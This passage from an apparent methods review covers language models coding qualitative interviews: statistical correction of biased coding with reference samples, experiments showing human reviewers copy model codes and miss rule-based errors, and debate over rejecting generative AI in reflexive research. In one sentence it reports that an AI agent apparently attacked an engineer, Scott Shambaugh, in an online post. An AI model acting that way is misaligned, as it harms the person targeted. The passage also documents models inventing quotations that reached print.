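The 31% therefore best describes the risk across a broad mixture of large text studies with models from 2024 and 2025, and it may not hold for a particular interview study with a newer model. The team's own checks suggest that uncertainty in the human results changes the figures little. Card's criticisms also do little to weaken the comparison with random labels, because all the models were tested on the same hypotheses.

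### Correcting the model with a reference sample

A team with a reference sample can measure the uneven errors and remove them from its results. The simplest correction has two parts:

corrected share = model's share over all passages + average of (human code − model code) in the reference sample

Each code counts as 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not. In the example of the two clinics, suppose the team hand-codes 100 random passages from each group. At clinic B, on average, 30 of the 100 will express distrust, and the model will have missed 12 of these and wrongly coded 3.5 of the others. The average difference between the hand codes and the model's codes is then (12 − 3.5) / 100, or 8.5 percentage points. Adding this to the model's 21.5% gives 30%. At clinic A, the model misses 3 and wrongly codes 3.5, so the correction is −0.5 points and the result is again 30%.

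The next table compares this with other ways of using the same 100 passages. The figures are averages over many possible samples.

| Method | Group A | Group B | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's codes only | 30.5% | 21.5% | 9.0 points | 2.8 points |
| Human codes replace the model's where available | 30.4% | 23.2% | 7.2 points | 2.8 points |
| One correction for both groups | 34.5% | 25.5% | 9.0 points | 2.8 points |
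| Separate correction for each group | 30% | 30% | 0 | 5.0 points |
| 100 hand-coded passages per group, no model | 30% | 30% | 0 | 6.5 points |
| All 500 passages per group coded by hand | 30% | 30% | 0 | 2.9 points |

Replacing the model's codes with human ones where they exist leaves the model's errors in the other 400 passages. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, this approach produced false differences in 30% to 38% of cases. A single correction for the whole dataset fixes the overall share but not the false gap between the groups, because it moves both groups by the same amount. The team has to decide which groups it will compare before it draws the sample, so that each group has enough hand-coded passages.

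The standard error is 5 points because each group's 500 passages are only a sample of what its patients might say, and the correction uses only 100 of them. The variance of a yes-or-no code that applies 30% of the time is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. The variance of the difference between human and model codes is 0.065 in group A and 0.148 in group B. The variance of the gap is 2 × 0.21/500 + (1/100 − 1/500) × (0.065 + 0.148), or about 0.0025, and its square root is 0.05.

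A correction is therefore worth making if the difference between the model's codes and the human ones varies less than the human codes themselves, as it does here. If the model guessed at random, applying the code to 30% of passages, the standard error would rise to 8.7 points, higher than if the model were ignored. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) makes the same point about surveys, where the correction adds noise when the model's answers carry little information.

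Coding more passages by hand reduces the standard error much more than having the model code more. Increasing the model-coded passages from 500 to 5,000 per group would lower the standard error only from 5.0 to 4.7 points. Increasing the hand-coded passages from 100 to 200 per group would lower it from 5.0 to 3.8.

These figures assume that the passages are independent. If the 500 passages come from 15 patients, the real standard errors are larger, and the team should calculate them by patient.

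### Two general methods

Researchers often want to estimate more than a share, such as the effect of age on distrust after allowing for sex and clinic. Two methods extend the correction to such analyses.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, introduced design-based supervised learning. It gives every passage an adjusted value, which then takes the place of the code in the analysis. In its simplest form, the value is

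model's code + (human code − model's code) / probability of hand-coding

for the passages in the reference sample, and just the model's code for the rest. In the example, the team hand-codes one passage in five, so it multiplies each difference by five. A distrustful passage that the model missed gets 0 + 5 × (1 − 0) = 5, and a false alarm gets 1 + 5 × (0 − 1) = −4. These values make no sense for a single passage, but each corrected error stands in for four similar ones that nobody checked, so the averages come out right.

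The full method replaces the model's code in this formula with a prediction of the human code, based on the model's code and other facts about the passage. The team fits the prediction rule on one part of the data and applies it to another. The result is correct on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as the team knows each passage's probability of being chosen for hand-coding. The team can therefore hand-code difficult passages more often than easy ones, provided it sets the probabilities itself and gives every passage some chance of selection.

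Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the result instead of the individual codes. The researcher runs the analysis on the model's codes, uses the reference sample to estimate how much the result would change with human codes, and adjusts it by that amount. For a simple share, this is the same correction as in the example.

Both methods treat the human codes as correct. If the human coders also overlooked the hints at clinic B, the corrected result will contain their error, and its confidence interval will not reflect it.

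### What the correction costs

Correcting for the model's bias makes a study less likely to detect a real difference. Suppose distrust actually appears in 35% of passages at clinic A and 25% at clinic B. With 100 hand-coded passages per clinic, the corrected analysis would find a significant difference about half the time. Using only those hand-coded passages, a study would find one about a third of the time, and coding all 1,000 passages by hand would raise that to more than nine times in ten. An analysis of the model's uncorrected codes would nearly always find a significant difference, but would estimate it at 16 percentage points instead of 10.

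Baumann and colleagues found this trade-off on a large scale. Design-based supervised learning greatly reduced false differences. A related method, confidence-driven inference, concentrates hand-coding on passages where the model is likely to be wrong. It lowered the rate of false differences to the expected 5% with as few as 100 human codes. But the corrected analyses missed real differences up to 60 percentage points more often than analyses that mixed human and model codes without correction.

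That comparison makes the loss look larger than it is, because an uncorrected mixture detects real differences partly by reporting differences everywhere. A fairer comparison is with the human codes alone. On average, analysing only the hand-coded texts gave fewer wrong conclusions than any of the corrections. With 1,000 human codes and none from the model, the combined risk was about 20%. Those codes were correct by definition, so the remaining risk was ordinary sampling error from analysing fewer texts, which is included in the study's "wrong conclusions".

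In theory, a correction should usually do better than the human codes alone, as it does in the example. Card was surprised by the result and suspects that a few unusual cases distorted the average. Card also cites a second study, by Eddie Yang, Yaosheng Xu and colleagues, which found that most analyses needed about 800 to 1,000 human codes before design-based supervised learning helped. Card is unsure whether they compared the method with human codes alone, which is the comparison that matters.

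*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) tested the corrections on four datasets that experts had fully coded. The researchers ran a regression on each dataset with all the expert codes, then checked how close each method came to that result with only some of them, repeating every test 250 times. Prediction-powered inference was always closer on average than those expert codes alone, and design-based supervised learning was closer still at almost every sample size.

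On a dataset about misinformation, however, design-based supervised learning did worse than the expert codes alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not explain why. Both methods also became unstable with fewer than 200 expert codes, so the team did not test smaller samples. A regression with several variables needs more data than a comparison of two shares, but many interview projects would struggle to hand-code even 200 passages and still have enough left for a model to save any work.

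The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far an estimate was from the correct one, while Baumann and colleagues counted results that crossed the significance threshold in the wrong direction. A small improvement in precision can change the first measure a lot and the second very little.

Two years before Baumann and colleagues' study, Egami and colleagues explained that they had created design-based supervised learning for researchers who care more about avoiding bias and having confidence intervals that contain the true value at the stated rate than about keeping the average error small. In their tests on 18 tasks, the method achieved both goals, and its average error was similar to that of methods without such guarantees. They limit it to projects in which all the documents are available from the start and the coded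 text is the outcome of the analysis. On this view, lower power accurately reflects how little a small reference sample can show.

### Passages with no single right code

These corrections all assume that every passage has one correct code, but some passages, such as line 4 of the invented interview, do not. Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range for such cases instead of forcing a decision.

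The range runs from the share with every ambiguous passage coded as a no to the share with every one coded as a yes. If 130 of 500 passages clearly express distrust and another 40 could be coded either way, the share lies between 26% and 34%. If the second clinic has the same numbers, the gap between the clinics could be anything from −8 to +8 percentage points. A reported gap of 5 points would depend entirely on how the coders had coded the ambiguous passages.

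To find ambiguous passages without reading every one, the team can judge ambiguity in a random sample and use disagreement among several models as a rough guide for the rest, corrected in the same way as the codes. Nakamura and colleagues advise treating a passage as ambiguous whenever a second reading is defensible. Wrongly marking a passage as ambiguous only widens the range, while missing an ambiguous one can make it too narrow. If many passages are ambiguous, the range may be too wide to be useful, which suggests the codebook needs more work.

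### Studies that report no counts

Many interview studies don't calculate a share or a p-value, so they have no number to correct. In Big Q research, which does not treat codes as right or wrong, error rates have no clear meaning. But uneven coding can still affect the findings of such studies.

Some claims imply counts without reporting them, which makes them harder for a reader to question. "Patients at clinic A were more likely to distrust the staff" makes the same comparison as the two-clinic table, but without the figures. "Most participants" also implies a count, and here over-coding is the greater danger. Suppose a patient has 20 passages in the data and expresses no distrust in any of them. If the model wrongly codes 5% of such passages as DISTRUST, and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of coding at least one of the 20 that way. If the researcher counts everyone with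 at least one coded passage, most patients could appear distrustful even if none were. The researcher can prevent this by reading each participant's coded passages before writing "most".

Under-coding affects which passages the researcher reads. A researcher who uses the model to collect everything about distrust will see 135 of the 150 relevant passages from clinic A, but only 90 of the 150 from clinic B. The 60 passages missing from clinic B are likely to differ from the rest, because the model misses hints more often than open statements. The resulting theme may describe distrust as something patients say directly, when half the patients in the study tended to express it indirectly. Correcting the percentages would not fix this, because the researcher needs to read the missing passages.

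A researcher can still learn from a reference sample by reading it, without using it for a statistical correction. In 50 random passages from clinic B that the model left uncoded, the researcher would find about eight hints of distrust, since 60 of the clinic's 392.5 uncoded passages contain one. In 50 from clinic A, the researcher would find about two. Finding several similar omissions in one group is a good reason to read all of that group's transcripts. In a study of 15 or 20 interviews, that is often less work than building a reference sample large enough for a statistical correction.

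## Do the people who review a model's coding catch its mistakes?

People who review a model's codes tend to accept them. They catch obvious mistakes much more often than errors that depend on the codebook's rules. Much of the advice on using models in qualitative research relies on this kind of review.

### Seeing the model's codes first

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. Most of them coded excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. They applied a codebook of 20 codes, written by community workers, to 200 excerpts. Five crowdworkers coded each excerpt, and a code counted if at least three of them applied it.

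One group worked without help. The others saw the codes GPT-4 had suggested, either as a plain list, as a list labelled as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the answer form.

| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's codes that at least three of five people applied | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's codes that all five people applied | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 against the crowdworkers' codes | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain list) |
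| Excerpts coded "Basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 (plain list) |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The suggestions would have changed the study's findings. "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest code for personal motivation when people worked alone, but it tied for second most common when they saw GPT-4's list. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. The suggestions did not save time, although part of the extra time may have come from a question asking people to rate the suggestions. People who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers.

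The majority vote probably magnified the shift. If each of five people independently applied a suggested code 45% of the time, at least three of them would apply it in about 41% of cases. If each person's rate rose to 70%, that figure would rise to about 84%. A moderate change in individual choices could therefore double the overlap with the model.

The experiment shows that people's codes moved towards GPT-4's, but not whether they became more accurate, because there were no known correct codes. The crowdworkers' own codes may have been a poor standard. They agreed only weakly to moderately with one another in a preliminary test, and in Nakamura and colleagues' tasks, 165 other crowdworkers agreed with the trained coders less than language models did. Some of GPT-4's suggestions may have pointed people to codes they had overlooked, but the results would look the same if GPT-4 had misunderstood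 a code and people had copied the mistake.

### A test with planted errors

To measure accuracy, researchers need a task with known answers. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed the table, the rules for reading it, and a figure "according to the AI". But the researchers had chosen the figures themselves and planted errors like those language models had made on the same task.

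Each person's score covered seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one. People judged 66% to 68% of the tables correctly. Someone who rejected every figure without looking would have been right on 57%.

How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of miscopied figures, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be recognised only by applying the rules. In another table, 79% of people rejected a correct figure that took specialist knowledge of how companies count emissions from electricity to recognise as correct.

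Interview coding has similar kinds of error. An altered quotation is like a miscopied figure, because a reader can find it just by comparing it with the transcript. A wrong code is like a figure that breaks the rules. On line 6 of the invented interview, for example, the patient does mention ringing, but CONTACT is wrong because the codebook excludes imagined calls. Human review is therefore probably weakest on wrong codes, which a text search also cannot catch.

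The researchers also tested ways to make people more careful. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants did not help, and neither did showing people three wrong figures at the start. When people had to enter the correct value for every figure they rejected, they rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer correct ones. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures.

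Both experiments used crowdworkers, who had no stake in the results and little knowledge of the material. Researchers who conducted the interviews should do better, but neither experiment shows by how much.

### Why reviewed codes make a poor reference sample

People who code a reference sample after seeing the model's codes will copy some of its errors, and comparing the model with that sample will miss them. This is why GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79 although its codes had not changed. Agreement between the human coders also rises because they have all seen the same suggestions, so a high kappa no longer shows that they understood the codebook in the same way.

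The statistical correction for a model's errors also fails when the reference codes come from reviewers who miss most of those errors. In the earlier example of two clinics, a reference sample of independent human codes removed the false gap of 9 percentage points that the model had created. If reviewers instead saw the model's codes and fixed only three in ten of its errors, the corrected shares would be about 30% and 24%, leaving a false gap of about 6 points. The result would also look more precise than it was, because the reviewers' codes would rarely differ from the model's.

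### Coding blind first

The remedy is for people to code the reference sample before they see any of the model's codes. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts in several languages reveal about the speaker, coders made their own first judgement before they saw the model's output, and could then compare the two.

A team that lets coders change their minds at that point should keep both versions. The first codes measure how far the model and people agree when they code independently, and the revised codes can go into the analysis. Where the two versions differ, a third person who does not know which is which can judge them, as the outside expert did for Liu and colleagues.

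Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *TACT*, describe a procedure that uses blind coding twice. Three models from different companies draft a codebook and later apply it. Before seeing the draft, researchers develop their own codes from a random tenth of the data (between 50 and 150 items) so that they can look for codes the models missed. After the models have coded everything, the researchers code a second random sample, at least a tenth of the data, without seeing the models' answers.

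The team tested the procedure on 256 discussion threads from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. In the first sample, they found no codes that the models had missed. In the second sample, of 50 threads, the researchers' codes agreed with the models' majority codes at a kappa of 0.79 for the basic version and 0.85 for a version in which other models criticised each answer.

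This agreement is not fully independent. The researchers did not see which codes the models had given the 50 threads, but they used a codebook the models had drafted. The models had also taken their evidence from all 256 threads, so the researchers may have read parts of the second sample while reviewing the draft. A stricter test would keep the second sample out of the drafting stage.

### What checking costs

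Coding texts blind, without seeing a model's codes, takes longer than checking the model's codes, at least in some tasks. For *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 short texts, and they agreed with the model and with each other 70% to 80% of the time. When they labelled texts blind, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to checking. With two people and so few texts, this is weak evidence that checking was as good as blind labelling.

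The extra time for a reference sample is usually small. At the speed of Schroeder and colleagues' unassisted crowdworkers, one person would need about an hour and a half to code 100 excerpts. A careful researcher would take longer, but the sample would still be a small part of a large project.

Checking all of a model's coding takes much more work than checking only the passages it coded. Suppose a code belongs on 100 of 1,000 passages, and a model correctly applies it to 70 of them and wrongly to 20 others. A reviewer who reads only the 90 coded passages can remove the 20 errors but cannot find the 30 that the model missed. Finding them all means reading the 910 uncoded passages too, which is the work the model was supposed to save.

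Checking a random sample of the model's codes takes less work, but finding no errors can make researchers too confident. If a reviewer who never misses an error checks 59 random codes and finds none, the true error rate is very likely below 5%. If the reviewer notices only 31% of errors, as people did with rule-based errors in the emissions task, the same result is compatible with an error rate of about 16%.

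Choudhuri and colleagues' test illustrates how much work remains for people. Two researchers coded 50 threads before seeing the draft and another 50 at the end, so they closely read 39% of the data. They also checked two draft codebooks, of 80 and 87 codes, against the evidence for each code. After the first round of coding, they had to revisit 34 codes that the three models had applied too inconsistently. Finally, they read the models' reasons for the codes they had given a random tenth of the threads.

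A program traced all 1,405 quotations to their threads, so the researchers didn't have to. The model calls cost about $35 for the basic version and $86 for the fuller one, so the researchers' time was probably the main expense. In a larger project, the blind samples would make up a smaller share of the items. With 3,000 items, the same rules would require people to code 450, or 15%.

Participants in workshops held in 2025 felt that checking a language model's analysis properly was "more work" than doing it from scratch, according to *What can we learn from running qualitative analysis 129 times*, a trainer's summary of the workshops. They ran the same prompts repeatedly on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, then checked the themes and the quotations behind them. All four models produced plausible themes, but they also invented quotations and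 attributed some to the wrong people. None consistently chose relevant quotations.

That was their impression, not a measurement of time, and the trainer teaches this kind of evaluation. The models are also more than a year old. Still, the complaint is plausible for small studies, because a reviewer has to know the interviews nearly as well as someone who has analysed them to judge whether a quotation is relevant and typical.

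### Invented quotations that reached print

The best-documented cases of invented quotations reaching print come from journalism and publishing. On 13 February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica published an article about an AI agent that had apparently attacked an engineer, Scott Shambaugh, in an online post. According to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*, Shambaugh pointed out that the article's quotations were false. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site took the article down two days later.

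The retraction notice, Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026), acknowledged that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called their publication "a serious failure of our standards". The site already had written rules against publishing unlabelled AI material and had for years covered the risks of relying on AI. It reviewed its recent work and found no other cases. OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, identifies the tools as ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Claude Code.

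A book about AI and truth had the same problem after much more editing. Rosenbaum (2026), in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, reports that 26 quotations in the book did not hold up. Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine the language. The manuscript then went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes, and editors and proofreaders challenged its citations. Five days after publication, a reporter from *The New York Times* asked for the source of one quotation.

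Rosenbaum says the editing caught obvious faults, such as dead links, but missed some errors that read smoothly. Rosenbaum also believes that AI "fixed" some genuine quotations during editing. If so, checking the first draft would not have been enough.

People outside the editing process exposed both errors. The engineer who had supposedly said the words caught one, and someone who asked for a source caught the other. Invented quotations in an interview study are less likely to be caught, because participants are usually anonymous in the paper and may never read it, and other readers rarely have the transcripts.

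### What people miss without a model

People also make mistakes when they work alone. Even the most accurate of the human papers that Jowsey and colleagues checked contained a few altered quotations. In *WhoSaidIt*, people had labelled more than 10,000 texts in large batches, and the team later relabelled a subset on which people and the model disagreed. In this subset, more than 90% of the labels people had applied were correct for eight of the nine labels, but people had often missed about half of the texts that deserved a label.

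One of the missed texts was the Italian sentence "Questo non sembra vegetariano!" ("This doesn't look vegetarian!"), which the model had correctly labelled as coming from a vegetarian. These figures exaggerate how much people miss overall, because the subset contained only disagreements, but they show that a model can be useful as a second reader.

Reviewers can also correct a model when they have the passage in front of them. Nyaaba and colleagues had three experienced researchers each review a model's codes for an interview transcript about teacher education in Ghana, with every code tied to its source text. The researchers reworded, deleted and rejected codes, and added their own where the model had been too literal or had missed the context. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it is unclear how many errors they overlooked.

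A team can combine these strengths by having a person code each passage first, then showing them the model's codes next to the text so they can add anything they overlooked. A wrong suggestion is probably less likely to mislead someone who has already made their own judgement.

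## How do these errors affect qualitative researchers' trust?

Crowdworkers who saw GPT-4's codes felt more confident in their own answers, although there was no sign that the answers had improved. Researchers' trust in a tool, meaning their willingness to rely on it, is also separate from its trustworthiness, meaning whether its work deserves that reliance. They can trust a model that codes badly or refuse one that would have coded well.

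The usual account of trustworthiness in qualitative research comes from Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba's *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985). They proposed four criteria to replace the quantitative ideas of validity, reliability and objectivity, and a model's errors can weaken a study on all four.

| Criterion | Question | Errors that damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Would participants recognise the account as true to their experience? | Invented quotations; joined quotations that change the meaning |
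| Transferability | Does the account give enough detail for readers to judge whether it applies elsewhere? | Generic codes; quotations from only the first few pages |
| Dependability | Can the researcher account for each step of the analysis, including changes? | Codes that differ from one run to the next |
| Confirmability | Can someone else trace the findings back to the data? | Quotations with no source; themes with no passages behind them |

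Some qualitative researchers accept only part of this list. Lincoln and Guba's main technique for establishing credibility was to ask participants to check the findings, but Braun and Clarke reject this technique for reflexive work.

### What researchers say and do

The largest survey, *Generative AI in Sociological Research* (Alvero, Stoltz and colleagues, 2025), covers sociology as a whole. It went to authors from 50 sociology journals between January and June 2025, and 433 replied. They had little trust in the output of generative AI, but many expected it to improve. About a quarter still used it weekly in their research, mostly for help with writing. This use requires little trust, because researchers can quickly judge whether a sentence reads more smoothly.

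Fewer respondents used it for analysis: 22% of those who used computational methods and 14% of the others. The first figure includes people who used it to write or debug programs, so the share who had a model code interviews was probably small. Attitudes did not depend much on how familiar people were with the tools or how often they used them, so inexperience does not explain the distrust. Only 24% of the authors who used computational methods and 11% of the others replied, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

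Cabanillas-García, Sánchez-Gómez and del Brío-Alonso (2025), in *Voices of Researchers*, put open questions to 214 researchers who had published qualitative studies. In answers from April to September 2024, the researchers valued AI for organising material, first-round coding, transcription, translation and summaries, but worried about reliability, privacy, consent and loss of interpretive depth. One question was directly about ethical implications, which probably prompted some of the worries, and the sample was not meant to be representative.

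Schroeder, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2024) interviewed 20 researchers between June and August 2024 for *Large Language Models in Qualitative Research*. Fourteen had tried language models for collecting or analysing data. They were most comfortable using them to reword text or suggest ideas. One had used a model to translate interviews and consent forms, then asked a native speaker to check the result.

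Most of those who had tried coding with a language model were disappointed. They called the output vague or generic, and one said the initial codes were so abstract that the response was "not trustworthy at all". One researcher had more success using a purpose-built system to search millions of Reddit comments for gender-based harassment, and then analysed the results by hand. Another, who had coordinated a large team of coders, thought a model might apply an agreed codebook more accurately than the team had.

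Seven of the 20 said they could be confident in a model's output only if they checked it, and three called it unacceptable not to check. Two thought that having conducted the interviews themselves would help them notice when a model had misread one.

The interviewees based most of their opinions of language models on ChatGPT's website. Some had tried coding with it, found the results mediocre and concluded that no language model could help them. In Liu and colleagues' comparison two years later, which model did the coding mattered more than whether a model or a person did it, so experience with one chatbot is a poor guide to the others. The interviewees were also not typical of qualitative researchers. Sixteen were graduate students, and the team recruited mostly through personal contacts.

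### Why excerpts earn more trust than codes

Ngo, Nguyen Van and colleagues (2026) built ChatQDA, a chat tool that runs a small open model on the researcher's own computer (*Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models*). Two novice and two more experienced researchers coded a five-page interview transcript by hand, then spent an hour coding it again with the tool. Afterwards they rated the tool from 1 to 5 and explained their ratings.

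The average rating was 3.0 for overall trust and 3.75 for speed. With only four people, changing one rating by one point moves the average by 0.25, so small differences are not meaningful. The published mean and median for reliability imply individual ratings of 1, 3, 4 and 4.

The participants found the tool acceptable for picking out excerpts but less dependable for labelling them. One estimated that the excerpts were about 50–60% accurate. That would be alarming if a researcher published them unchecked, but it can be tolerable in a first pass that someone will check against the transcript. The participants' trust in the excerpts probably depended more on how easy they were to check than on how accurate they were.

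The codes were harder to check and less consistent. One participant noticed that the tool had found 8 excerpts but had 10 when it assigned codes. Changing the instructions changed the results immediately. The tool also gave each excerpt its own code instead of grouping related excerpts under one.

When a speaker made a claim and illustrated it later, the tool often excerpted the claim and left out the example. Checking each excerpt against the transcript would not reveal this omission. The participants were well placed to notice it because they had already coded the transcript by hand. Someone who started with the tool might have trusted it more.

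In *DeTAILS*, Sharma, Cochrane and Wallace (2025) tested a tool that lets researchers inspect and edit the model's work at every stage, from the codebook to the themes. Eighteen qualitative researchers used it to analyse Reddit posts and said that this transparency and control helped them trust it. The novices among them sometimes trusted fluent output too much.

The participants' edited versions stayed close to the model's output, which Sharma and colleagues describe as strong alignment. The crowdworker experiment suggests another explanation, that people adopted what they saw. The study does not show which explanation is correct, because the participants did not code the same posts without the tool.

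Participants also spent much of their reflection verifying the model's output instead of questioning their own assumptions. Even if a reviewer catches every error, checking takes attention away from the researcher's own interpretation, which reflexive analysis needs.

The table compares how easily researchers can check different kinds of output with how they spoke about them.

| Output | How to check it | What researchers reported |
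|---|---|---|
| Reworded sentence | Read it | Widely used, even by people with little trust in AI |
| Translation | Ask a speaker of both languages | One researcher used it after such a check |
| Excerpt | Search the transcript, then read it for omissions | Acceptable if a person reviews it |
| Code | Apply the codebook again | Often generic or inconsistent |
| Theme | Know the whole dataset | Useful as a suggestion, but several wanted people to decide |

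This pattern comes from what people said in interviews. An experiment that planted different kinds of error and measured trust after each would test it better.

Accurate quotations could also make people trust incorrect codes. When "I would ring it" passes a text search, the wrong code CONTACT beside it looks verified too. A tool that guarantees its quotations should therefore make clear that nobody has checked the codes.

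### The open letter against generative AI

In an open letter in October 2025, 419 qualitative researchers from 32 countries rejected the use of generative AI for reflexive analysis. Tanisha Jowsey, who had led the Copilot study, wrote the letter with Virginia Braun, Victoria Clarke, Deborah Lupton and Michelle Fine. It appeared in *Qualitative Inquiry* as *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research* (Jowsey, Braun and colleagues, 2025).

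Glessmer's (2026) approving blog post, *Currently reading Jowsey et al. (2025)*, lists the signatories' three reasons: generative AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research should be done by people, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter toxic content for it. The signatories treat the third as an ethical objection but see it as connected to the other two. None of the three depends on how often models misquote people.

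The first two reasons follow from how reflexive analysis works. Line 4 of the invented interview, "So my sister drove me to the hospital that night", could mean several things. A researcher who has cared for a sick relative might see the burden on the sister, while another might see the patient's doubts about the clinic. In reflexive analysis, researchers develop a reading and reflect on how their own experience shaped it, rather than deciding which reading is correct. A model can produce either reading, but it has no experience of caring for anyone to reflect on.

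The argument therefore does not depend on the claim that models lack understanding, because even a model that understood line 4 perfectly could not do the researcher's own reflecting. The claim matters more when several people analyse the data together, as reflexive researchers sometimes do. A colleague can contribute a reading, explain what led to it and take responsibility for it. A model can also give reasons, but nobody knows how accurately they describe how it reached its answer.

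This is a strong reason for reflexive researchers not to hand their coding to a model, but a weaker reason to accept the signatories' wider position that generative AI is "inappropriate in all phases of reflexive qualitative analysis", including initial coding. A researcher could finish an analysis, ask a model to find passages that contradict a theme, and still decide what those passages mean. To rule this out on methodological grounds, the signatories would have to show that even late use steers the interpretation. The crowdworker experiment supports that concern when people see a model's codes first, but it did not test people who had already reached their own conclusions. The environmental and labour objections would still apply.

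People also disagree about how far the rejection extends. The title limits it to reflexive research, but De Paoli points to the sentence "Qualitative research should remain a distinctly human practice". That would also cover a team that applies a fixed codebook and measures agreement, even though the argument about reflexivity does not apply to such work.

### Are the limits built in?

Nguyen and Welch (2026) conclude in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Qualitative Data Analysis* that management researchers who adopt generative AI uncritically will run unacceptable risks, and that interpreting meaning is inherently human. In passages that De Paoli quotes, they attribute the models' limits to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and to generating text one token at a time. They argue that better prompts, technical improvements and larger models cannot remove these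 limits. They also criticise the "unwarranted trust" of people who treat models as neutral instruments.

This is too pessimistic about quotations. Training made Chen and Ou's small model copy text far more accurately, and a program that looks up the quoted line eliminates misquotation.

The evidence on codes is mixed. Recent models agreed with Nakamura and colleagues' coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, but the larger models that Baumann and colleagues tested created no fewer false differences between groups than the smaller ones. When a model makes more errors on some groups than on others, researchers have good reason not to treat it as neutral, though they can correct the errors with independent human codes.

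Accuracy tests cannot settle Nguyen and Welch's claim about interpretation, because if interpretation is human by definition, a model that produced the same analysis as an expert would still not have interpreted anything.

### De Paoli's argument from Turing

De Paoli thinks the critics are asking the wrong question. In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of whether a judge could tell a machine's written answers from a person's. De Paoli similarly asks whether an artificial system could produce an analysis close enough to a human analyst's. The system includes the researcher who writes the prompts, examines the failures and changes the procedure, so the model does not have to be reflexive on its own.

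De Paoli answers nine objections in the style of Turing's paper. One objection is that models do not understand, and De Paoli replies that we cannot observe understanding directly in other people either. Another is that models are too opaque, and De Paoli replies that we trust aeroplanes without knowing how they work. De Paoli's answer to the evidence of invented quotations is that human authors also make mistakes. For example, the Copilot paper said another study had used ChatGPT when that study had used Llama.

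De Paoli is right that a claim about what models can never do needs evidence when it concerns observable results. The reanalysis of one of the Copilot datasets is a good example.

Some of these answers are stronger than others. Passengers can trust aeroplanes because regulators certify them and investigators publish the causes of accidents. Models that code interviews have no comparable record, so the comparison supports testing them more than trusting them. The answer about human mistakes is reasonable for a model that rarely misquotes, but not for Copilot in the 2024 experiment.

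A bigger difficulty is deciding how close two themes must be to count as a match. De Paoli compared the model's themes with those Dunn and colleagues published on parents with borderline traits, mostly by reading the labels. Nine of the 11 published themes had a counterpart, but some matches were loose. De Paoli paired "Lack of insight" with "Professional Support Challenges", which is largely about practitioners' own difficulties. The impact of trauma had no counterpart until a later analysis produced a sub-theme about it.

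De Paoli also knew which themes came from the model and had designed the procedure that produced them, whereas the judge in Turing's test does not know which answers come from the machine. Liu and colleagues' comparison was closer to Turing's design because it was blind.

A stronger test would give several teams the same interviews and the same number of hours, and let half the teams use a model. Experts who did not know which teams had used one would then judge the finished analyses. This would show what the model adds to a person's work, which the combined result alone cannot show.

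Even a good result would not persuade a reflexive researcher, because how someone reaches an interpretation is part of the method. De Paoli describes choices such as reusing familiar scripts and setting the temperature to zero as reflexivity. Recording these choices makes the process easier to follow, but Braun and Clarke's reflexivity is mainly about how the researcher's assumptions and position shape their reading of the data. De Paoli does not think the model did better than Dunn and colleagues.

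### Replies between a ban and full automation

Other replies followed in *Qualitative Inquiry* in early 2026. *Beyond Binary Positions* (Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues, 2026) agrees with De Paoli that a total ban is a mistake, because rejecting the technology entirely could stop methods from developing and isolate qualitative research from other fields. It calls for critical use by researchers who understand the tools.

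Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, object that generative AI covers many models rather than a single method, and that researchers can configure some of these models themselves. They argue that the models suit qualitative work because they take account of context and the text as a whole. This is a good answer to critics who generalise from ChatGPT or Copilot. But a model's ability to use context does not answer the signatories' point about who should do the interpreting.

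Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the signatories' concerns about meaning, bias and environmental harm but does not think they justify rejecting every use of generative AI. Greenhalgh proposes distinguishing analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. This is the right distinction in principle, but it can be hard to draw in practice. The crowdworkers were free to reject GPT-4's suggestions but accepted most of them, so a model can largely determine the result even when a person is formally in charge.

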